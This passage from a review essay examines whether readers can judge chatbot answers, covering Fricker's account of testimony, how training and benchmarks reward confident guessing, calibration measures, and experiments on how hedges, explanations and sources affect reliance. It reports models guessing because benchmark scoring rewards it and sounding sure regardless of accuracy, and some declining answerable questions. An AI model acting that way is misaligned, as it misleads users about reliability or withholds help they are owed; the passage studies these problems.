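Fricker never required goodwill, so Löschke's notion of credibility is close to what she calls trustworthiness. He too has to say what truthfulness means for a model, and he gives three rules for its design. The model shouldn't nudge people towards a particular course of action, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to have expertise it lacks. The last rule requires it to mark its fields of expertise clearly and address gaps in its information openly.

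These rules set a standard for developers without addressing what the model believes, but a reader can't easily tell from one answer whether a model meets it. A flattering answer and a correct one may agree with her in the same words. If a model pretends to know about syrup doses, she will notice only if she already knows the limits of its knowledge. Löschke seems to allow for this when he says that people should treat an AI expert's advice as one reason among others, and never as a replacement for their own reasons. Ruth would then consider the chatbot's answer along with the label on the bottle.

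### What a reader would have to know about the model

Fricker's hearer forms a small theory of why the speaker said what he said. A reader could form one about a chatbot, but she would need different evidence. The model may have given "2002" because its training text contained that date several times in connection with Kalai. Or the text may have contained few mentions of his doctorate, and the model produced a year that was plausible for a computer scientist of his generation. Only the first explanation supports the answer, but she would expect the same fluent sentence in either case. To tell which is right, she would need to know how well this model does with obscure biographical facts and whether it had searched for the answer.

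She would also have to know whether anything besides the facts had influenced the answer, which is roughly what remains of the sincerity condition. Her wording might have influenced it if she had suggested a date and the model tends to agree with users. If she had asked about a product, the developer's commercial interests might have influenced it too.

Finally, monitoring requires that she would notice signs of error if there were any, so she has to know what the signs are in this model and whether she can pick them up. Iizuka gives a simple calculation of how much depends on this. Let a be the share of the chatbot's statements that are true, and let b be the probability that the reader judges a statement correctly, so that she believes a true one with probability b and a false one with probability 1 − b. The share of her resulting beliefs that are true is

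ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If a chatbot is right 60 percent of the time and a reader judges its answers correctly 90 percent of the time, the share of the answers she accepts that are correct is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93 percent. A reader with good enough judgment could therefore find an unreliable chatbot useful. But if she judges chatbots only as well as people judge liars, which is correctly 54 percent of the time, the share falls to about 64 percent, barely above the 60 percent she would get by believing everything.

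Iizuka says nobody yet knows whether AI systems signal their falsehoods as well as people do, or whether readers could detect signals of a different kind. He doesn't claim that real readers have a filter as good as the one in his example. He also mentions the ELIZA effect, in which people unconsciously treat a program as human. A reader under its influence might apply the filter she uses for people, even if she had a better one for machines. A reader's skill at spotting lies may work with a colleague but fail with a chatbot, as Ella's failed when she changed schools.

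Hardly any reader could discover all this from her own conversations. She might learn how well one model answers questions in her own field, where she can recognise mistakes, but its abilities are uneven, so she can't safely assume the same about a field she doesn't know, such as medicine. For that she would have to rely on people who have tested the model. Their reports are ordinary human testimony, and on Fricker's view she needs evidence that they are competent to test it and have no reason to exaggerate its abilities.

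## How training shapes a model's tone and confidence

Unlike ordinary readers, researchers who test language models can compare the wording of thousands of answers with the correct ones and examine models at different stages of training. Their results suggest that a model can sound sure of an answer, true or false, because of the text it learned from, the people who rated its answers and the tests its developers wanted it to pass.

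### The style of the training text

A model first learns its style from pretraining text. Someone who knows where Kalai studied may write a biographical note about him, but someone who doesn't know is unlikely to publish a page saying so. Biographical notes and reference works therefore contain many plain statements of titles and dates and few admissions of ignorance. A model that has learned this style tends to answer with a plain statement even when the training text didn't contain the fact.

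Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't prevent most false answers, even if developers also removed every error from the text. This seems to be partly because such examples reflect what their writers didn't know, which may be quite different from what the model has failed to learn.

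The probabilities inside a pretrained model can still be informative. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Pretraining encourages calibration because it penalises a model for giving the actual next token too low a probability. Later training has other aims, including pleasing raters.

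### Raters who dislike doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of how raters affect a model's tone, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it tested models available between June and November 2023. The study put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 versions of the instructions, and collected 125,244 answers. Most versions asked the model to indicate how certain it was.

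Without such a request, the models rarely expressed certainty or doubt. Across the other instructions, about 20 percent of answers expressed certainty, with phrases such as "I'm confident", and 14 percent expressed doubt. On average, 47 percent of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. This figure excludes plain statements, which made no explicit claim to certainty.

The wording did give some indication of whether an answer was right. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53 percent of the time and answers that expressed doubt 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. But most users wouldn't have seen this difference, because they don't usually ask a chatbot how certain it is.

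Zhou and colleagues then looked for the stage of training at which the models began to sound sure. They compared three versions of GPT-3 and several versions of LLaMA-2. The pretrained versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, and so did the GPT-3 version that developers trained only on examples of good answers. The versions trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than doubt.

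The researchers also tested a reward model, which predicts raters' choices in preference training. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86. A language model trained to raise this score would learn to leave out hedges.

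The reward model was trained on pairs of texts in which raters had marked the one they preferred. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent. Raters therefore tended to prefer plain statements over ones that expressed doubt or certainty.

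The difference in the raters' choices is small, and the collections don't show what caused it. A rater who rejects a hedged answer may dislike the hedge, or may have noticed that the other answer is correct. Correctness is less likely to explain the reward model's scores, because the openings contained no answer that could be right or wrong. But people seldom hedge about capital cities, so a hedge may have been more out of place there than it would be in an answer about a dissertation.

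Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces false answers, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It could therefore raise the share of true answers while removing a cue that helps readers find the false ones.

### Why tests reward a guess

Developers also want their models to do well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. Its expected score from guessing is

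p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and its score from declining is 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is greater than 0. A random guess at someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, so over 3,650 such questions a model that guesses would gain about ten points on a model that admits it doesn't know.

A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t, such as 75 percent, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from guessing is then

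p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, this is greater than 0 only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Their 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A model that gave "2002" a probability of 67 percent would average 0.67 − 0.33 × 3, or −0.32, by answering, so it would do better to decline. With a probability of 90 percent, it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6, and should answer.

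The penalty can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini with its older o4-mini. The first three rows below give their results per 100 questions, and the other rows show the scores under different penalties.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
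| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

Overall, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But 24 percent of the answers it gave were correct, against 46 percent for GPT-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half the questions. Both models guessed too readily for a threshold of 75 percent, since they scored below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question.

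Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is an exception among newer tests, because its main score is lower for a wrong guess than for declining to answer.

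Developers use benchmark scores to choose between data, designs and training methods, so a cautious version of a model may lose to one that guesses. They may also use a benchmark in training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When developers train a model on its answers, a reply without a matching number gets no reward, even if it sensibly admits ignorance.

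An experiment shows how the first of these could work in practice. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have a reason not to adopt this method.

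This doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from benchmarks, and the argument explains guessing better than it explains tone. If a grader accepts "probably 2002" whenever it would accept "2002", the hedge doesn't affect the score. Test scores therefore do nothing to preserve the hedge when raters favor answers that sound sure.

### Three measurements of confidence

To find out whether a model is calibrated, researchers need a number for its confidence in each answer. On a multiple-choice test, they can use the probability the model assigns to each option. For open questions, they can use token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

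Confidence expressed in ordinary words has to be converted into a number before it can be measured. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, workers on an online platform rated how confident thousands of sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its predictions were typically off by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5's. Any such conversion is approximate because people interpret hedges differently. The researchers think one person could reasonably take "I believe" to mean 30 percent and another 70.

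A common measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 50 percent confidence, of which 18 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, and the error is

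0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A reader who wants to know which answers to check needs a different measure, called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all. The imagined chatbot that says "80 percent sure" every time, and is right 80 percent of the time, has a calibration error of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. In the invented record of the colleague's 100 answers, his hesitation has an AUROC of 0.80.

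The same study measured AUROC for several models on SimpleQA, treating a refusal to answer as zero confidence:

| Model | Ordinary wording | Wording when told to hedge if unsure | Stated percentage | Agreement between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not reported |
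| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, agreement between repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the colleague's hesitation did. The model's stated percentages did nearly as well, but its ordinary wording didn't help. GPT-5's percentages were also much more informative than its wording. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were useless, but its hedges were very informative once the researchers had told it to hedge.

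A model's token probabilities, wording and stated percentages can indicate different levels of confidence because training affects them differently. Pretraining encourages token probabilities to match how often things occur, while raters respond to wording. Few ordinary texts follow a fact with a percentage, so the percentages a model states probably depend on what its later training included. The model may therefore have information about its own accuracy that doesn't appear in its normal prose.

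GPT-5 mini did well even with ordinary wording, perhaps because it often declined to answer and the study counted this in its favour. On NQ-Open, an easier set of questions, its ordinary wording had an AUROC of only 0.54. Calibration error also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that always sounds 95 percent sure will seem well calibrated on an easy test and badly overconfident on a hard one. GPT-5's ordinary wording had a calibration error of 0.47 on SimpleQA, a hard test.

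### Whether recent models' wording tracks their accuracy

Most hedges a reader sees are ones the model produces without being asked. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied such hedges in five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super, at the end of May 2026. They asked each model 142 factual questions, first in full and then with an essential detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

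The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. A hedge was therefore evidence of error, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, and 64 percent of hedged answers were wrong. But three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The absence of a hedge had a likelihood ratio of 88.9/75.3, or about 1.2, which is roughly what Levine's judges achieved when they decided whether to believe students who denied cheating. About 56 percent of all answers were right, compared with only 60 percent of unhedged answers. The AUROC was 0.56.

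When a question lacked a detail, about a third of the responses were requests for clarification or refusals. The rest were answers based on a guess about what the question was about, and 52 percent of them were wrong. Hedges appeared in 27.3 percent of these wrong answers and 22.3 percent of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing detail or stated the assumption behind the answer.

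The study's instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from hedging, and 14 of the questions referred to answer options that the models couldn't see. The researchers also had to relabel 247 replies after scoring, because both raters had mostly counted requests for clarification as errors. These weaknesses seem unlikely to have hidden a strong connection between wording and accuracy.

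A model's hedges may be informative to someone who knows how that model uses them. For example, a model that uses "perhaps" when it is 80 percent confident would mislead a new user but not a regular one. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, and estimated the models' internal confidence in each claim by checking how often repeated answers contradicted it. They then averaged the internal confidence behind each hedge.

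The same hedge reflected a fairly consistent level of internal confidence within one set of questions, but a less consistent one across sets. Predictions of GPT-5's internal confidence based on its hedges in one set would have been off by an average of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same kind of question and 0.26 for a different kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence differed very little from one hedge to another.

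Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across sets of questions. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. A regular user could therefore learn that this model's hedges mean less confidence than its plain statements, but she couldn't conclude much from its choice between "probably" and "perhaps".

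The studies used different questions and instructions, so it is hard to say whether models' wording tracks their accuracy better than it did in 2023. The newer results for ordinary wording are mostly close to chance, so any improvement seems small. Some newer models, such as GPT-5-thinking-mini, are much more willing to decline to answer, which is also informative to a reader.

*Know2Guess* (2026) shows that declining has its own difficulties for smaller open models. The benchmark mixes questions that a model should answer with questions that it should decline. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92 percent of the questions it should have declined and only 6 percent of those it should have answered, but it answered just 48 percent of the answerable questions correctly. A reader therefore couldn't assume that an answer from it was right. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but it also declined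 36 percent of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11 percent of the questions it should have declined.

### Training a model to hedge at the right time

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to hedge when it is unsure. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports that this instruction reduced the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4's wording on SimpleQA from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, but hardly changed GPT-5's results. The instruction also helps only people who think to give it, so the researchers tried to train a model to hedge by default.

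The researchers began with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 200 questions from SimpleQA. They generated ten answers to each question and assigned one of five confidence levels based on how much the answers agreed. Larger models then wrote sentences that answered the question with that level of confidence, from firm statements to refusals. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of these question-sentence pairs and tested it on other questions.

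| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA calibration error | SimpleQA AUROC | NQ-Open calibration error | NQ-Open AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Before training, told to hedge if unsure | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| After training | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

On NQ-Open, the model's wording was uninformative before training and a fairly useful cue afterward. The gain was smaller on SimpleQA, where the simple instruction worked better than training, even though the training questions came from that test. The model still sounded far too confident there, and its calibration error barely changed.

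*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* also trains a model on suitably hedged answers. Success is measured by a score that compares how decisive a claim sounds with the model's internal confidence. The score is 1 if they match perfectly, 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 0 if the model sounds most certain when it is least confident.

Both methods aim to match a model's wording to its internal confidence, which is only an indirect guide to truth. If a model gave the same wrong dissertation title every time, its answers would agree, and the training would teach it to state the title firmly. Such training can help a reader notice when a model is unsure, but not when it is consistently wrong.

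### Fillers and intonation in spoken assistants

A chatbot that speaks can say "um", pause, or let its pitch rise at the end of an answer. In people, mental effort causes some of these signs, but developers may have added fillers to a synthetic voice just to make it sound natural. A voice model trained on recordings of people could also learn where speakers usually say "um" without learning what made them hesitate.

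If an assistant said "um" before randomly chosen answers, listeners couldn't use it to judge accuracy. If the assistant learned from human speech to say "um" before difficult words, the "um" might be slightly informative, since difficult words may be more common in answers to difficult questions. But the assistant would also say "um" before a long chemical name even when the name was correct.

Pauses raise a similar problem. An assistant may be silent because it is generating a long answer, searching the web or waiting for a slow connection. A search might make its answer more reliable, so a listener who took the silence as a sign of doubt would draw the wrong conclusion.

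Developers could make these sounds informative by generating several answers to the same question, measuring how far the answers agree, and having the voice hesitate only when they don't. The hesitation would then be about as informative as the agreement, which for gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA would mean an AUROC of up to 0.78. To find out whether an existing assistant does anything like this, researchers would have to compare its delivery with its accuracy over many answers, as Goupil and Aucouturier did with human voices. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* lists intonation, pitch and hesitation among the signs of confidence that current methods for studying models don't capture.

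### Doubts in displayed reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and some chatbots let the reader see it. It often contains phrases such as "wait" and "let's check", which a person might mutter while solving a problem. The working can contribute to the answer, as when DeepSeek's R1 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out.

A model that writes "wait" in its reasoning may be correcting itself, or it may have already settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined the written reasoning of three open models on mathematics and science questions, and located the point at which each answer was settled. It then counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check". "Wait" and "but" were among the most common of these words both before and after that point.

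Doubts could still show that the final answer is more likely to be wrong. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) studied models that classified things people said in classrooms and explained their choices. Hedges such as "might", "could" and "I think" were more frequent in the explanations of wrong classifications. The paper describes this partly as filler that covers for weak reasoning and partly as successful calibration. In either case, hedging is a useful cue for readers if it accompanies errors often enough. The paper reports that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be too small to help a reader judge a single answer.

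These two findings are compatible. A particular "wait" may be weak evidence of whether the answer is still changing, while the amount of doubt in the whole text is related to whether the answer is right. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) tries to use this relationship by comparing how often hedging and checking words appear in a model's working. Since reasoning models express doubt in different words, it builds a separate vocabulary for each model from examples of that model's working. A reader who switched models would have a similar problem, because a phrase that signalled trouble in the first might be routine in the second.

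Working through a problem can also improve the wording of the final answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports that GPT-5's hedges matched its accuracy better when it generated about 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning per question than when it answered with minimal reasoning. Readers can benefit from this improvement without reading the reasoning. Even with this much reasoning, though, GPT-5's ordinary wording on SimpleQA still seems to have been close to chance as a sign of whether an answer was correct.

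## How readers respond to confidence, detail and polish in AI answers

Very few readers know how reliably a model's wording indicates its accuracy, so they have to judge an answer by visible features such as how confident it sounds, how long it is, and whether it gives reasons or links. In experiments that varied several of these features, readers noticed them and changed their behaviour, as Fricker would want, but they often responded just as strongly when the feature had nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

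### Measuring reliance

In a typical experiment, participants get a question they probably can't answer, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain more water, along with an AI system's answer. If a participant gives the same answer as the system, the researchers count her as relying on it. This measure is rough because she might have given that answer anyway, so some researchers add a group that never sees the system's answers.

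Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may say she distrusts chatbots and still copy an answer because she is in a hurry. Some of the experiments measured only what participants said about their trust or confidence, so they are weaker evidence of what people would accept.

A feature that makes people accept more right answers may also make them accept more wrong ones. The relevant measure for monitoring is the likelihood ratio of acceptance, which is the share of right answers people accept divided by the share of wrong answers they accept. To collect enough wrong answers, researchers often make the system wrong half the time, which is much worse than current chatbots do on most questions. Participants' overall scores are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the two acceptance rates are still informative.

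### Hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI system. The other three saw answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a chatbot that searches the web, and half of these answers were wrong. A control group saw the answers without hedges. The other two groups saw a hedge added to a random half of the answers, which were otherwise unchanged. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

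The researchers report how often participants were right, which for yes-or-no questions also shows how often they agreed with the system. For the group without AI, the table shows how often people reached the system's answer on their own.

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 77.9% | 35.3% | 2.2 |
| Control group, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 1.3 |
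| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.6 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.4 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 1.6 |

Wrong AI answers misled people most often when they contained no hedges. People in the control group, who saw these plain answers, agreed with 67 percent of the wrong ones, although they could have searched the web. Without the system, people would have agreed with only 35 percent. First-person and impersonal hedges both reduced agreement with wrong answers. Overall, the first-person group was right 72.8 percent of the time and the control group 63.9 percent, a statistically significant difference. The impersonal group was right 67.9 percent of the time, but its difference from the control group could be due to chance. The figures in the table come from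 an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, so small differences between rows mean little.

The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The hedges still helped because they prompted people to check elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own search for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the plain ones. Checking helped because the system was often wrong.

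With a more accurate system, random hedges could make readers less accurate. Suppose the system had been right 95 percent of the time and the impersonal group had responded as it did in the experiment. People in that group would have been right about 92 percent of the time after a plain answer and 81 percent after a hedged one, mainly because hedges made them reject more right answers.

Participants didn't know that the hedges were random, and most came up with an explanation for them. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, perhaps because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. Fricker expects hearers to form a theory of why a speaker said something, and participants did roughly that, but most of them settled on a false one.

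First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 in the control group. A developer that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to leave such hedges out, even if they make users more accurate.

People respond to small differences in wording too. Zhou and colleagues, who tested models' tone in 2023, also measured how often people would rely on answers with different openings. 4 percent relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 percent for "I am sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". Each experiment had only 25 participants, so one person accounts for 4 percentage points, but the difference between the first phrase and the last is far too large to be due to chance. Readers seem to draw fine distinctions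 between phrases that models don't use consistently, since Liu and Cohan found that which hedge a model uses reveals little about its internal confidence.

### Hedges in other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar method to compare English with French, German and Japanese. For each comparison, they recruited 45 people who spoke both languages. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and 30 in the other language. Participants saw only the beginning of an AI answer to each question, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

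When the opening expressed strong certainty, participants relied on the answer 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. The same people made the choices in both languages, so this can't be because they were more trusting than the others. Hedging is more common in Japanese, and readers used to seeing "I think" as politeness may not take it as a sign of doubt.

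Models hedge more in Japanese, but this gave Japanese readers little protection because they discounted the hedges. In a separate test with multiple-choice exam questions, 59 percent of the expressions of confidence that GPT-4o used in Japanese were weak.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of overreliance by multiplying the error rate of a model's strongly worded answers by the rate at which people rely on strongly worded openings. For GPT-4o in English, these rates were 11.26 percent on the exam questions and 66.34 percent, which gives a risk of about 7.5 percent. The estimate for GPT-4o in Japanese is 11.7 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it is 25 percent in English and 55 percent in Japanese.

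These are predictions, because nobody in the experiment accepted or rejected an actual answer. The reliance figures come from geography questions and the error rates from exam questions. The calculation also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, but a reader who saw the whole answer might recognise some mistakes. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89 percent of the time, so relying on them was not reckless. The finding that the same hedge affects readers differently in different languages doesn't depend on this calculation and is better supported.

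Most answers contain no expression of confidence, and these may be the most persuasive. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on statements that claim certainty. The raters who help train the models also prefer plain statements.

All three experiments found that clear expressions of doubt make people less likely to accept an answer. The experiments were not fully independent, because Rathi and colleagues took their questions from Zhou and colleagues. Expressed doubt has a less simple effect on the trust people report. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust.

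### Length and detail

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how people judge a model's accuracy from its explanations. Their 301 participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the correct answers and with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

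They looked for two differences between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model separate right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC.

People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The researchers then asked the models for explanations of three lengths, each with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

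When people talk to each other, detail can be a reasonable cue to honesty. Michaelian lists a lack of detail among the few genuine signs of lying, and a person who has seen something can usually describe it more fully than someone who is making it up. But a language model can write more about either a right answer or a wrong one when asked, and each extra detail is another claim that could be false.

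When Steyvers and colleagues showed people explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Because these hedges reflected the model's confidence, they also helped people decide which answers to doubt, whereas Kim and colleagues' random hedges could only prompt people to check.

The overestimation is harder to interpret than the effect of length, because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. A participant who knew from experience that chatbots usually do better would have overestimated their accuracy here, even if she had read each explanation carefully. The choice of questions can't explain why the same kind of answer seemed more credible when it was longer. But GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered the multiple-choice questions, are old models, and even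 the newest of the three was a version of GPT-4o.

### Explanations

An explanation, unlike mere length, gives the reader reasons she can examine. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer 48 factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants accepted nine of those answers. Their average confidence in those nine was 6.15 on a scale of 1 to 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted.

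The researchers then suggested asking ChatGPT follow-up questions, such as how confident it was or why it might be wrong. Participants tried the same tasks again, and in 44 of 47 cases they ended with the same answer. Their confidence rose 19 times and fell eight times. The group was too small to establish how often this happens, but the results suggest that questioning a chatbot can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

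In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with the help of an imaginary system called Theta. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts. Theta's answers were right half the time and came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

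| With Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Ratios below 1 mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, and the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more useful than the ratios themselves.

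Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less interested in asking a follow-up question. Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was right and, separately, why the wrong answer was right, and ChatGPT gave a paragraph of reasons each time. Theta's right and wrong answers were equally likely to have an explanation, yet 28 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it didn't have one.

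Many people in the first study thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Some of those who knew more about language models disagreed, and one said ChatGPT had only learned to produce text that looks like an explanation. When a person gives reasons for a belief, they can help a listener work out why the person holds it, and therefore whether the person is competent. A model's explanation may be a sound argument for its answer without revealing anything about how the model produced that answer, so a reader has to judge the explanation as an argument.

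Accepting more answers can make people more accurate when the AI is usually right. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 63 percent of the time with bare answers, 72 percent with explanations, 69 percent with sources and 74 percent with both. Explanations would have helped more than sources because most of the extra answers people accepted would have been true. Michaelian saw the same advantage in blind trust where most speakers are honest.

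The effect of explanations is one of the better-supported findings in this research. Kim and colleagues cite a smaller experiment by Si and colleagues, with 16 participants per condition, which also found that a language model's explanations increase people's reliance on its wrong answers. Many earlier experiments with other kinds of AI systems had similar results.

### Contradictions

Sometimes an explanation contradicts its answer. One of Theta's answers was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader who compared the two numbers could see that the true share was about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this.

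People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. In their comments, 19 participants said they had disagreed with Theta because it had contradicted itself. They monitored for error successfully without needing to know the subject or judge Theta's tone. Still, people usually accepted a wrong answer even when Theta's own explanation showed it was false.

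The comparison includes only three questions with contradictory explanations, because Kim and colleagues used contradictions they found in ChatGPT's text and didn't plant any. Those questions may also have differed from the others in some other way. In each case the explanation also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer, whereas a contradiction between two minor details might only have made readers suspicious. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a slip in its explanation. Si and colleagues also found that inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, which makes it less likely that the effect was peculiar to these questions.

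A contradiction can help readers only if they notice it. Theta's explanations were short and about everyday subjects. In a long answer about a drug or a contract, conflicting statements might be several paragraphs apart, and a reader might need some expertise to see that they conflict.

### Sources and citations

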